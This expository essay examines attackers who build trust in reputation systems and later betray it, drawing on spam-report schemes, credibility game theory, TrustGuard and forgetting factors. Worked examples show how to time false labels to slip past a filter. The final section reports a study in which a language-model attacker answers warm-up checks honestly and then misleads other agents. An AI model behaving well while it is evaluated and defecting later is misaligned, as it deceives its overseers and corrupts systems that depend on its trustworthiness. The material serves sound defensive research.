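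Each of these attackers lied at a constant rate from the first day instead of waiting to become trusted. When the researchers made the attackers' reports more accurate, more attackers became trusted, even at the strictest settings. Attackers who always reported correctly could eventually join the trusted group, but they made up less than 20% of it as long as they were a small minority of all users.

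The researchers modeled trusted attackers who stop reporting spam, but not attackers who earn trust and then begin to vote falsely. The scheme's rules did not penalize members for failing to report. The total needed to label a campaign was a fixed percentage of the size of the trusted group, so silent members raised the requirement without helping to meet it. With enough silent members, the scheme stopped catching spam.

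### The example account as a spam reporter

If the example account's owner reports four spam messages a week, each on a different day, and earns a reward every time, the account becomes trusted in week 6 (with α at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9). The next 44 weeks only raise its score from about 0.9 to almost 1, so a very long record gives little more influence than a short one.

In week 51 the owner marks 20 messages from one spam campaign as "not spam". If the trusted group has already recognised the campaign and β is 0.9, the first false report cuts the score to 0.1. If the group has not recognised it yet, the score does not fall, even if the group recognises the campaign later, because the published algorithm checks each "not spam" report only once.

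An account that has lost its trust can soon regain it. After one false report, it needs 21 rewarded days to pass the threshold again, and another 19 false reports add only one day to that. At four reports a week, the account is trusted again in week 57.

The 20 false reports would still fail, because in this scheme "not spam" reports cannot release a message, whoever sends them. This restriction does more to stop the attack than the trust score does. It also prevents honest users from rescuing legitimate mail. Zheleva and colleagues suggest that the trust people earn by reporting spam could help identify genuine "not spam" reports, but this would give patient attackers a way to release spam.

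Cloudmark's design lets users overturn a spam verdict. One account could not do this alone, but how well the design resists a group of accounts that build trust first depends on the unpublished formula for the trust factor. If the trust factor were the share of an account's past reports that agreed with the consensus, the example account's would fall from 100% to 90.9%, and the account would keep nearly all its influence.

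Under Zheleva's rules, patient attackers would do better to report legitimate mail as spam, which carries no automatic penalty. On the real data, the researchers set the total trust needed to label a campaign at 0.2% of the number of trusted users, or about 70 for a group of 34,803. Seventy fully trusted accounts could therefore move a newsletter to everyone's spam folder. So could 137 accounts with two rewarded days each, which would have scores of 0.51, so a year of good behaviour only halves the number of accounts the attacker needs.

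Zheleva and colleagues consider personal mail safe from this attack, because the attackers would have to report a nearly identical message. Subscribers can protect a newsletter by adding its sender to their approved senders, and the provider's staff can lower the trust placed in people who report mail that the staff consider legitimate. Unlike some recommender systems, neither scheme provably limits what a trusted voter can do.

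### Agreement as a measure of honesty

Both schemes treat agreement with other users as evidence of honesty, but agreeing is easy when most cases are obvious. Moore and Clayton's *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* studied PhishTank, where volunteers vote on whether suspicious websites are trying to steal passwords and other personal details. Between February and September 2007, voters rejected only 3% of the submissions on which they reached a verdict. Someone who voted "phishing" every time, without looking at the sites, would have matched the final verdict 97% of the time.

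A spammer could even create easy cases by sending junk mail and being the first to report it, because Zheleva's scheme rewards early reporters. The researchers recognise this danger and suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters. In their test on real data, they rewarded just the first reporter, which was safe only because nobody was trying to cheat.

Some evidence supports giving experienced users more weight. On PhishTank, voters rejected 44% of the submissions from people who submitted only once, compared with 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. But the comparison is partly circular, because PhishTank's 25 moderators cast 74% of all the votes that decided which submissions were valid.

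Moore and Clayton found 42 verdicts that PhishTank later reversed, including 12 that had been unanimous. In 39 of the 42 cases, voters had classified legitimate sites, including eBay's main site, as phishing.

Under Zheleva's rules, users lose trust when they disagree with the trusted group, even if the group is wrong. If attackers get a newsletter labelled as spam and β is 0.9, a single report of the error removes even a fully trusted subscriber from the group, which leaves fewer people to outvote the attackers next time. Zheleva and colleagues expect these users to regain trust by reporting reliably, but to do that they must agree with the same group that mislabelled the newsletter.

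Outside evidence can keep a spam filter from judging reporters only by whether they agree with each other. Cloudmark adds honeypots, which are addresses set up to attract spam, and treats them as high-volume reporters. Honeypots can help identify spam, but they don't provide evidence that subscribers wanted a newsletter.

Sirivianos and colleagues propose that mail servers check each other's reports against their own experience. A server's initial trust in another depends on how far its administrator trusts the other's administrator, as recorded in a social network. After each check, it updates that trust:

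new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × agreement with its own observation

The forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast old behaviour loses weight. In a simulation with 50,000 servers, a tenth could recognise spam themselves. The others identified 92% of connections from spammers with more than 50% confidence, and no legitimate sender was misjudged.

This rule is more lenient than Zheleva's strictest settings. If λ is 0.9, a fully trusted server's score stays above one half until the other server has checked seven completely false reports from it. Servers check only some of the reports they receive, so a server that betrays the others may get many more than six false reports through before its score falls that far.

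## An adviser who may be an enemy: the theory of credibility

Zheleva and colleagues simulated spam reporters who lied at a constant rate from their first day. A patient attacker chooses when to lie, and economists have studied that choice since the early 1980s. Their models are much simpler than real systems, but they give exact conditions under which an attacker gains by waiting to lie.

If two people with opposed interests deal with each other only once, talk achieves nothing. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) explains that if a message contained useful information, acting on it would help the receiver and hurt the sender, so the sender would do better to send one that contained none. A rational receiver therefore ignores what the sender says.

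This changes if the two will meet again and the receiver is unsure whether the sender is an opponent. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small amount of doubt about a player's motives can make a reputation worth building in a repeated game. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applied the idea to advice.

### Sobel's model

A receiver has to make a series of decisions and depends on an adviser who knows more. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver does not know which. Each round goes like this:

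1. Both learn how much the decision matters, which is its stake.
2. The adviser, who knows the right answer, recommends one of two options. Lying costs nothing in itself.
3. The receiver decides.
4. The receiver finds out what the right answer was, and so whether the adviser lied.

Let λ be the probability, in the receiver's view, that the adviser is a friend, and let q be the probability that an enemy would have told the truth in this round. Friends always tell the truth. After a true message, Bayes' rule gives

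new λ = λ / (λ + (1 − λ)q)

After a lie, λ falls to zero and the receiver stops listening.

Suppose λ, the probability that the adviser is a friend, starts at 50%. If an enemy would certainly have lied in this round, one true message raises λ to 100%. If an enemy would have lied half the time, λ rises to 67%. If enemies always tell the truth on such matters, λ stays at 50% however many true messages arrive. In Sobel's words, people become credible by "consistently providing accurate and valuable information". The information must be valuable because an enemy loses little by telling the truth about things that matter little.

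In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing strategy alone, the enemy compares the gain from lying now with the value of remaining trusted. When little is at stake, the enemy tells the truth, because this helps the receiver only a little and preserves the chance to lie about something bigger. When enough is at stake, the enemy lies. At stakes in between, the enemy may have to choose unpredictably between the two, because a receiver who knew exactly which decision enemies were waiting for would discount the advice on it. In the last round the enemy has no future trust to protect, so it lies whatever the stakes.

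### The price of waiting

Two rounds, with stakes s1 and s2, are enough to show the calculation. A receiver who follows true advice gains the stake, and the enemy loses the same amount. Following false advice reverses these payoffs. A receiver who ignores the adviser is right half the time and breaks even on average. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit gained in the next round.

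Assume that the receiver always discovers a lie and follows the advice until then. This is sensible if the adviser is more likely than not to be a friend, because the advice will then be right more often than wrong even if every enemy lies. The enemy has two plans worth considering:

- Lie at once. This yields s1, and nothing in the second round.
- Tell the truth first and lie in the second round. This yields −s1 + δs2.

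An enemy gains from waiting only if δs2 is greater than 2·s1. The factor is 2 because an enemy who tells the truth forgoes a gain of s1 and also gives the receiver a benefit of s1. With s1 = 1 and δ = 0.9, the second stake, s2, has to be above about 2.2.

The second stake must be much higher if the enemy does not know when the opportunity will come. Suppose the rounds continue indefinitely, and one decision in ten, at random, has a large stake B while the others have a stake of 1. An enemy who tells the truth until the first large decision can expect a total of V, where

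V = 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9V) + 0.1 × B

The enemy does better by waiting than by lying about a small matter if −1 + 0.9V is greater than 1, which requires B to be above about 13. B must be this large because the enemy expects to give good advice on several small matters first, and it takes a loss on each one.

Real attackers may lose less by being honest than Sobel's enemy does. The owner of the example account wants to get one kind of abuse past the filter and may not care whether the filter learns to block other kinds. If the owner loses nothing by labeling honestly, waiting is better as soon as δs2 exceeds s1, so a second stake of 1.12 is enough. A filter that gives more weight to users with a good record can make the second stake larger even if the messages are equally important. If it doubles a user's weight after a year, a false label in the second year does twice as much damage as one in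 the first.

### Useful work in the meantime

While the enemy waits, the receiver gets good advice. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which this benefit is large. A board fills a post for five terms, choosing a candidate each term. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board per term. A rival is worth 1 when pursuing the board's policy and 0 when pursuing a different one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the rival shares its aims. A rival who does not share them prefers the other policy, but values the post even more.

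For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, it starts with the rival, who behaves well for the first three whether friendly or hostile. In the fourth term, a hostile rival betrays the board half the time. If the rival behaves well again, the board's belief that the rival is a friend rises from one third to one half. The board is then indifferent between the two candidates for the last term, and in the equilibrium it chooses between them at random. A hostile rival who gets the fifth term always betrays the board.

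Even if the rival is hostile, the board's payoffs over the five terms add up to 3.875 on average, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. If the board had known from the start that the rival was hostile, it would have chosen the safe candidate and done worse.

That result depends on the salary. In the two-round game, where the enemy wants only to harm the receiver, the useful work outweighs the later harm if s1 is greater than δs2. But the enemy waits only if δs2 is more than twice s1, so an enemy who calculates correctly and values the future as the receiver does never plans to do more good than harm. The receiver can still gain overall if the enemy gets something else from staying, the attack fails, or the big opportunity never comes.

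Suppose each correct label from the example account improves the filter by v and each false one damages it by h. The account's total contribution is 200v − 20h, which is positive if h is less than 10v. For a large filter, the total might easily be negative. If other users would have labelled the same obvious messages anyway, v is close to zero, and if the abuse is rare, few correct labels offset the 20 false ones, so h is large.

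### What a clean record proves

People tend to put too much weight on an adviser's clean record. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had participants, mostly students, play a version of Sobel's game over 20 rounds. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One adviser in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong.

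About 28% of the human advisers told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round, twice the share the equilibrium predicts. They averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, while those who lied earlier averaged 292. Since 28% of the human advisers is 22% of all advisers, computers included, a receiver who had seen four true messages was slightly more likely to be facing someone about to lie than a truthful computer. Yet 57% of these receivers followed the advice more and more closely through the fifth round, and only 24% became more cautious in that round.

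Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that about three quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. The receivers knew that human advisers lied about half the time over the whole game, and many seem to have assumed that the lies were spread evenly. On that assumption, four true messages raise the probability of facing the computer from 20% to 80%. In sessions where receivers also knew what the advisers earned from misleading them, the tactic's advantage in earnings was statistically significant only in the first two games.

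A statistical filter can make the same mistake. Suppose its model is that honest users are always right and attackers lie at random half the time. The example account's 200 correct labels then multiply the odds that its owner is honest by 2^200, a 61-digit number. If the model is instead that attackers label correctly while they build trust, the same labels leave the odds unchanged.

### Lies that look like honest mistakes

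In Sobel's model, a friendly adviser is never wrong, so a single false message exposes an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move share prices. A wrong forecast may have been an honest mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

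An invented example shows how slowly occasional lies can erode an adviser's reputation. An honest adviser is right 90% of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but deliberately reverses one message in eight, which makes him right 80% of the time. Each wrong message halves the odds that the adviser is honest, and each right one raises them by an eighth, so it takes about six right messages to make up for one wrong one. The opportunist sends only four on average, so his reputation gradually declines. If the receiver starts out 99% sure that the adviser is honest, it typically takes about 100 messages, a dozen of them deliberately false, before the receiver thinks the adviser is as likely to be dishonest as honest. An opportunist who reversed every message would reach that point after about three.

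A highly trusted adviser may have little reason to protect its reputation. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) used a related model to calculate how often a biased adviser would lie at each level of reputation. Advisers with a very low or very high reputation lied most of the time, because one report would hardly change what the receiver thought of them. Those in between told the truth more often to build their reputation.

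In the long run, noise also hurts the opportunist. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when others observe behaviour only imperfectly, nobody can permanently keep a reputation for conduct they would not choose if their motives were known. An enemy who always acts like a friend never profits from the trust. Once the receiver is nearly certain that the adviser is honest, one bad result changes little, so cheating is tempting. But if the enemy keeps cheating, even rarely, the evidence accumulates until the receiver recognises the pattern. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same economists, studies private reputations, such as trust scores that a platform keeps hidden.

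The theorem offers limited reassurance to the operator of a filter. It implies that the reputation eventually disappears, but an attacker may need only a single success before then, and an attacker who can open a new account can escape the old account's record.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that restricting insiders' trading may be necessary where honesty is hard to verify. This reduces what a liar can gain without anyone having to identify the liar. The equivalent for a filter would be to stop users from choosing which messages they label, as Ilagan's design does by assigning messages at random.

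### Honest advisers who protect their reputation

Sobel, and later Benabou and Laroque, assumed that honest advisers tell the truth, but Morris asked whether they would. In Morris's model, the honest adviser wants what the receiver wants, while the biased adviser wants the same outcome whatever the facts, such as more money for a favoured programme.

Sobel's enemy might lie in either direction, so neither recommendation is suspicious in itself. When everyone knows which way a biased adviser leans, recommending that course looks bad even if it is right. Suppose each adviser has a hint about the right answer that is correct 75% of the time, and the receiver begins with a 50% belief that the adviser is honest. An honest adviser reports the hint. A biased one recommends spending whenever the hint favours it, and half the time when it does not. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs that the adviser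 is honest:

| Recommendation | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | 46% | 29% |
| Do not spend | 67% | 67% |

Advisers gain credibility by opposing spending and lose it by supporting spending, whether or not their advice is right. Honest advisers who want the receiver to listen next time therefore have a reason to oppose spending they believe is justified. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough compared with the present one, present advice carries no information.

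Attackers of filters also have a known bias. They usually want abuse marked as safe, so a "safe" label on a borderline joke is more suspicious than an "unsafe" one, and a labeller who wants to keep a high trust score has a reason to call the joke unsafe. Zheleva's spam scheme creates a similar incentive, because it automatically penalises only "not spam" reports. Most volunteers probably never think about their score. Paid labellers have more reason to, because they want more work, and Morris mentions the hope of being rehired as one source of concern about reputation.

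The argument also holds only if nobody can check the adviser's information. If advisers could prove afterwards what they had known, concern for reputation could keep them honest. But it is hard for an adviser to prove whether they really found a joke offensive.

Reputation can still be useful. Morris weighs the distortion against two benefits: biased advisers restrain themselves to look honest, and the receiver learns which advisers are biased. Any of the three effects can be the largest. Information is lost completely only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so the loss does the least harm. However, a designer cannot simply correct for excessive caution, because *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) found conditions under which concern for reputation pushes unbiased experts in the opposite direction.

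### Starting small

The two-round calculation suggests that receivers who can control the stakes can defend themselves by raising them gradually. Sobel's enemy waits only if the next stake is more than 2/δ times the present one, or about 2.2 times when δ is 0.9. If the receiver doubles the stake each round, the enemy does best to lie in the first round, for a gain of 1. After ten doublings the stake is 1,024, and every remaining adviser is a friend. If the receiver instead jumps from 1 to 1,024 in one step, every enemy tells the truth in the first round and lies in the second.

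The method works even if friends are rare. Suppose only one adviser in a hundred is a friend. The receiver loses 0.98 on average by following the advice in the first round, but the ten later rounds with the occasional friend are worth about 8 in present value. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion for partnerships in which each side doubts the other and they set the stakes together. In the best equilibria, the partners generally start with small stakes and raise them over time. Good and bad types separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

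Many relationships begin with low stakes that rise over time. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, study buyers who give a supplier in a developing country a trial order before a large contract. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, countries usually disarm in phases because one huge step would be disastrous for the side that complied if the other cheated. In online experiments reported in *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, the person relying on an agent earned more when stakes started low and rose than when they stayed the same.

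Starting small is much weaker against attackers who lose nothing by being honest. They wait whenever the next stake is more than 1/δ times the present one, where δ is their discount factor. With δ at 0.9, the receiver can raise the stakes by only about 11% per round, and a thousandfold increase takes 66 rounds instead of ten. An attacker who plans years ahead might have a δ of 0.999 per week, which reduces the value of a success by about 5% a year. To keep that attacker from waiting, a filter could raise a user's weight by no more than 0.1% a week, and doubling it would take more than 13 years.

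A filter can let trust grow faster if honest behavior sets the attacker back. Some recommender systems tie each user's influence to how useful their past ratings proved, so an attacker can gain influence only by improving the recommendations. Similarly, the filter could trust the example account only for correctly labeling the kind of abuse that its owner wants to let through. The owner would then have to spend 50 weeks teaching the filter to block that abuse.

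## Peers that alternate between good and bad behaviour

In Sobel's model a single lie ends the relationship, because friendly advisers never make mistakes. Few real systems can be so strict. In a file-sharing network, connections fail, downloads arrive damaged and people rate each other unfairly, so a network that expelled users after one bad report would soon lose many honest ones. Designers therefore have to let users regain trust, and an oscillating attacker exploits this.

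In 2005 Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu published *TrustGuard*, a design for a reputation system that penalizes peers (users' computers) for alternating between good and bad behaviour. Peers rate each other after every transaction and look up another peer's trust value before dealing with it.

### What the attacker pays for trust

Srivatsa and colleagues start by measuring how much an attacker pays. Let B be a peer's behaviour, meaning the fraction of its transactions that it carries out honestly at a given time, and let T be its trust value. Both lie between 0 and 1. When B is above T, the peer is behaving better than its trust value suggests, which counts as work done to build a reputation. When T is above B, the peer is misusing its reputation. The attacker's cost is the work minus the misuse:

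cost = long-run average of (B − T)

A good trust system makes this as large as possible for attackers and keeps T close to 1 for honest peers.

Suppose a peer alternates between ten days of honesty and ten of dishonesty. On a scale from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest), its behaviour averages 0.5. If its trust value is an average of its recent behaviour, that value also averages 0.5 in the long run, however long the system's memory is. The peer therefore has no net loss, because its misuse of trust on the bad days cancels its work on the good ones. In simulations without special protection, Srivatsa and colleagues found net losses close to zero for every memory length and every rhythm of cheating. To make a peer lose by alternating, a system has to give bad behaviour more weight than good, or reduce trust faster than it restores it.

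The measure is less useful against a patient attacker. If the example account attacks once and is honest from then on, the measure goes to zero in the long run under any rule that eventually restores trust in it. The measure also counts all transactions equally, so it misses stake mismatch.

### Present, past and change

TrustGuard updates trust once per interval, such as a day or a week:

T = αR + βH + γD

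R is the average rating in the present interval. H is the peer's history, a weighted average of R over earlier intervals. D is the change, R − H. The controllers engineers use to keep a machine steady likewise combine the present reading, the accumulated past and the rate of change.

The weight γ has two values, a small one for improvements and a large one for declines. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend a value below β for improvements and above β for declines. This has a surprising effect on peers with good records. Let α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and γ = 1 for declines. Replacing D with R − H gives, for a peer whose behaviour has got worse,

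T = 1.2R − 0.2H

so a better history now lowers trust. Take two peers that were both honest in half of this week's transactions. The one with a perfect history gets 0.40, and the one with a history of 0.6 gets 0.48. The first has changed more, and the formula treats a sudden change as a warning.

The history can also give some intervals more weight than others. Srivatsa and colleagues compared three versions:

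- A plain average gives every interval the same weight.
- An exponential average gives each interval a fixed fraction, such as 0.7, of the weight of the one after it.
- A pessimistic average gives each interval the weight 1/R, so an interval with a rating of 0.25 counts four times as much as a perfect one.

The plain and exponential versions had similar effects. The pessimistic version made trust fall faster and recover more slowly.

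### Oscillation in simulation

Srivatsa and colleagues simulated a network of 1,024 peers in which attackers switched between good and bad behaviour every ten intervals. When the system's memory covered 5, 10 and 15 intervals, the attackers' costs were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02, so their cost was almost five times as high with the longest memory as with the shortest. Memory length may not explain the whole difference, because the weight of history was also raised from 0.8 in the shortest-memory run to 0.9 in the longest.

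An attacker who knows the length of the memory can switch at exactly that interval, so that each bad spell drops out of the record as soon as possible. Srivatsa and colleagues consider this the attacker's best plan. Switching at random times cost attackers 2.28 times as much as switching regularly, because they often failed to cheat when they were most trusted. Choosing a random level of honesty and keeping it for a random time cost 2.08 times as much. Varying behaviour in a smooth wave cost 1.36 times as much, because attackers lost trust while their behaviour was still getting worse.

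γ should be larger than β in this design, but in the runs with the shortest and longest memories, γ was 0.2 for declines, while β was 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. The reported results may therefore understate how well the recommended settings can work. Srivatsa and colleagues left the combined effect of the settings to later work.

A long record of each peer's behaviour takes up storage, which mattered in a network where ordinary computers kept the records. TrustGuard saves space with "fading memories". The first stored number covers the latest interval, the next covers the two before that, the next covers the four before those, and so on. Eight numbers cover about 256 intervals, or nearly five years if each interval is a week. In one test, a peer that had behaved badly for 100 intervals regained trust in ten intervals under a simple ten-interval memory, but its trust stayed low for longer under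 fading memories.

Delays in scoring weaken even a long memory. In TrustGuard, two peers exchange signed proofs before a deal so that both can rate it afterwards. If one withholds its proof, a trusted server settles the dispute, but this server is often offline to make it harder to attack. An attacker can save its cheating for those periods. When the server was offline for 5% of the length of the memory (three and a half days for a ten-week memory), the attacker's cost fell by 10%, and at 30% it fell by 34%.

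The formula also depends on honest ratings, and a peer that supplies good files may still lie about its competitors. When attackers colluded, weighting each rating by the rater's trust value failed even with few attackers. Peers got better results by giving more weight to raters whose past ratings resembled their own, and this still worked when there were many attackers.

### The example account under TrustGuard

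Suppose each interval is a week, α is 0.2, β is 0.8, and γ is 0.05 for improvements and 1 for declines. After 50 weeks of correct labels, the example account's trust is 1. In week 51 all 20 of its labels are false, so R is 0, H is 1 and D is −1. The formula gives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, but trust can't go below zero, so it drops to zero.

By then the filter has already accepted the false labels, because throughout week 51 it relied on the trust value from week 50. What the drop can do is limit the next attack. If the owner goes back to correct labels, that depends on how the filter calculates the history:

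| History | Trust after week 51 | Week 52 | Week 56 | Week 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all earlier weeks | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plain average of the last ten weeks | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Exponential average of the last ten weeks (factor 0.7) | 0 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Pessimistic average of the last ten weeks | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 |

(The pessimistic average divides by R, so a week with a rating of zero would have infinite weight. The last row counts such a week as 0.1.)

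With a plain average of the whole record, one honest week restores nearly all the lost trust. The owner could submit 20 false labels every second week and four correct ones in the weeks between. A filter that accepts labels from accounts with trust of at least 0.8 would accept 29 of these bursts, or 580 false labels, in 57 weeks. After that, a single honest week would no longer restore enough trust. Trust would fall to zero after every burst, but by then the owner would have submitted all of that week's false labels. Under the pessimistic average, the owner would have to wait until week 63 to attack again, and could submit only five bursts in the same 57 weeks.

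Retraining the filter every week, with each stored label weighted by its author's current trust, would undo the attack only briefly. After week 51, the 20 false labels and the 200 correct ones would all have zero weight. A week later, under the plain average, all 220 would return to almost full weight.

Shorter intervals would catch the burst sooner. With daily updates, an owner who spread the false labels over five days would get only the first day's four accepted at full trust. But an honest volunteer may submit only one label in a day, or none, and if that one label is wrong, the volunteer looks completely dishonest. In *DGTEN*, Usman and Lee (2025) describe the same trade-off in neural networks that predict who will trust whom: long intervals hide rapid on-off attacks, and short ones leave too little data. Their model scored up to 10.23% higher than the baseline under on-off attacks on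 two networks of Bitcoin traders who rate each other. The attackers added false distrust ratings in one period and did nothing in the next. They never gave honest ratings to earn trust, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who do.

### Forgetting factors and windows

A filter could instead use the simpler rule that Sirivianos and colleagues proposed for mail servers. Each user's new trust would be a weighted average of the old trust and the week's accuracy, with the forgetting factor as the weight on the old trust.

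*A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) examined how on-off attackers exploit forgetting in ad hoc networks, where devices pass on each other's data without fixed infrastructure. As with a filter judging the example account, slow forgetting lets past good behaviour hide an attack, while fast forgetting lets the attacker soon regain trust.

A hypothetical attacker illustrates the size of both effects. The filter accepts a week's labels from any account whose trust is at least 0.8 at the start of that week. The attacker starts with a perfect record, then submits only false labels in weeks when the filter will accept them and only correct labels in other weeks.

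| Forgetting factor | Bad weeks accepted in a row at the start | Share of bad weeks in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | one in three |
| 0.9 | 3 | about one in four |
| 0.99 | 23 | about one in five |
| 0.5 when trust falls, 0.9 when it rises | 1 | one in twelve |

In the first three rows, trust is an average of past accuracy, so a cut-off of 0.8 tolerates an average of one bad week in five. Changing the forgetting factor greatly affects how long the first attack lasts, but has much less effect on how often the attacker can lie afterwards. In the last row, trust falls quickly and recovers slowly, so the attacker can lie far less often. Sun and colleagues proposed a defence with the same aim. Its forgetting factor depends on the current trust value, so the system forgets good behaviour quickly and bad behaviour slowly. Zheleva's spam scheme similarly uses small rewards and large penalties.

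*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) simulated file sharing among 100 players over 2,000 rounds and found that permanent records did badly. Some players always shared files, some never did, and others decided based on the other player's generosity, defined as services provided divided by services received. Players could switch to whatever strategy seemed to earn the most. When they kept their identities after switching, a player who had always shared could become a "traitor" that stopped sharing but still received files because of its good record.

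When players kept permanent records, sharing thrived until one cooperator turned traitor after about 600 rounds. Other players saw how well the traitor did and copied it, and cooperation eventually collapsed. When players used a short history or gave old actions less weight, they detected traitors quickly and cooperation stayed high.

A player's generosity ratio is the number of services it has provided divided by the number it has received. A player that has provided 600 and received 600 has a ratio of 1. If the other players keep a permanent record, it can stop sharing and receive another 600 services before its ratio falls to one half. If they look only at the last 50 rounds, its ratio falls to one half after 25 rounds.

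Longer memories worked better in TrustGuard but not in Feldman and colleagues' simulation, where traitors keep defecting and the main danger is that others notice too late. TrustGuard's attackers return to good behaviour, so the danger is that others forgive them too early. TrustGuard can use a long history without reacting slowly because its present rating and change term respond to a betrayal at once. In Feldman and colleagues' simulation, the history had to be used both to detect new betrayals and to remember old ones.

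The best window length also depends on whose behaviour the score is meant to influence. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) studied sites that show a seller's average rating over a fixed number of recent sales. One bad rating lowers a ten-sale average by up to a tenth for ten sales, and a hundred-sale average by up to a hundredth for a hundred sales, so a seller who cares little about distant sales has less to fear from the longer window. Aperjis and Johari found that larger windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful but high-quality sellers less truthful. No single window is therefore best for everyone, and attackers may be more or less patient than the honest users a site had in mind when it chose its window.

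Hörner and Lambert (2021), in *Motivational Ratings*, asked which rating would make a worker try hardest. They proved that, in a standard economic model of workers who care about their reputation, the best rating is the sum of two scores, each of which the rater can update from its previous value and the latest results. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that one score reflects the rater's beliefs about the worker and the other reflects the worker's preferences. A trust value with a single forgetting factor is only one such score, so it cannot provide the strongest motivation in this model.

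Hörner and Lambert also found that working harder can lower some of a worker's future ratings. Similarly, in TrustGuard, a better history reduces a peer's trust in a week when its behaviour declines. However, Hörner and Lambert's model is about getting more effort out of a worker, and an attacker who plans to leave after one success has no future ratings to worry about.

### The price of harsh penalties

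Honest users also have bad weeks. A volunteer who gives four labels a week and gets one in ten wrong has a history value of about 0.9 under TrustGuard's formula with a plain average. The next table shows how a larger penalty for declines affects this volunteer and the example account, again with α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and a cut-off of 0.8.

| γ for declines | Example account after week 51 | Volunteer after one mistake in four | Volunteer after two mistakes in four | Share of weeks that leave the volunteer below 0.8 |
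|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 34% |

The harshest setting excludes the volunteer after about a third of all weeks. A setting of 0.2 also brings the attacker below the cut-off, but excludes the volunteer much less often. In every row, the example account's 20 false labels have already taken effect. A harsher setting helps only if the attacker still has false labels to submit, or if the filter weights labels in proportion to trust instead of using a cut-off.

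The forgetting rule that lowers trust quickly and restores it slowly also underrates this volunteer. Ordinary mistakes lower trust in large steps, and it recovers in small ones. The volunteer's trust averages slightly less than 0.8, compared with 0.9 under an ordinary forgetting factor, so the filter would often ignore labels that are 90% accurate.

Pessimistic weighting does better here because it responds to how bad a week was. Over a long memory, the volunteer's scattered mistakes reduce the history only from 0.90 to about 0.86, while one completely false week reduces trust in the example account for ten weeks. The weighting heavily penalises honest people whose mistakes come all at once, such as a reviewer who misreads a new guideline, or the crowdworker in Mou's study whose accuracy collapsed for about 20 images and then recovered. A long punishment also gives the owner of a ruined account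 more reason to open a new one.

Srivatsa and colleagues cite a result by Dellarocas that a system needs to store ratings only from the most recent interval, but they point out that the result assumes error-free ratings and fully rational participants. In their own simulations, using past history steadied trust values when a few ratings were wrong or dishonest.

### Language-model agents that behave during the warm-up

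*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of an attacker who first earns trust. In each group, several copies of a language model discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and revised their answers as they went. The questions tested common sense or asked which software tool suits a task. One agent was an attacker, instructed to defend a wrong answer and rebut the others.

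The person running the system gave each agent a trust score based on questions with known answers. The scores appeared next to the agents' messages, and the instructions told agents to treat them as the main factor in deciding whom to believe. Abedini and colleagues compared three ways of setting them:

- *Warm-up.* The agents first answer ten test questions. An agent's trust is its accuracy squared, so eight correct answers out of ten give a score of 0.64. The scores then stay fixed.
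- *Random checks.* Every agent starts at 0.5. On a random fifth of the real questions, the system compares the agent's first answer with the truth and adjusts its score.
- *Warm-up plus random checks.* The scores start from the ten test questions and change with the later checks.

The table shows the percentage of honest agents' correct answers that the attacker turned into wrong ones. It covers only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker present.

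| Attacker | Trust scores | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | None | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong from the start | Random checks | 35 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong from the start | Warm-up, then fixed | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct during warm-up | Warm-up, then fixed | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 |
| Correct during warm-up | Warm-up plus random checks | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 |

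The warm-up was the best defence, or tied for best, for every model when the attacker gave wrong answers from the start. It was far worse than no defence when the attacker answered the ten test questions correctly. With GPT-OSS-120B, that attacker's success rate rose from 9% without trust scores to 95% with them.

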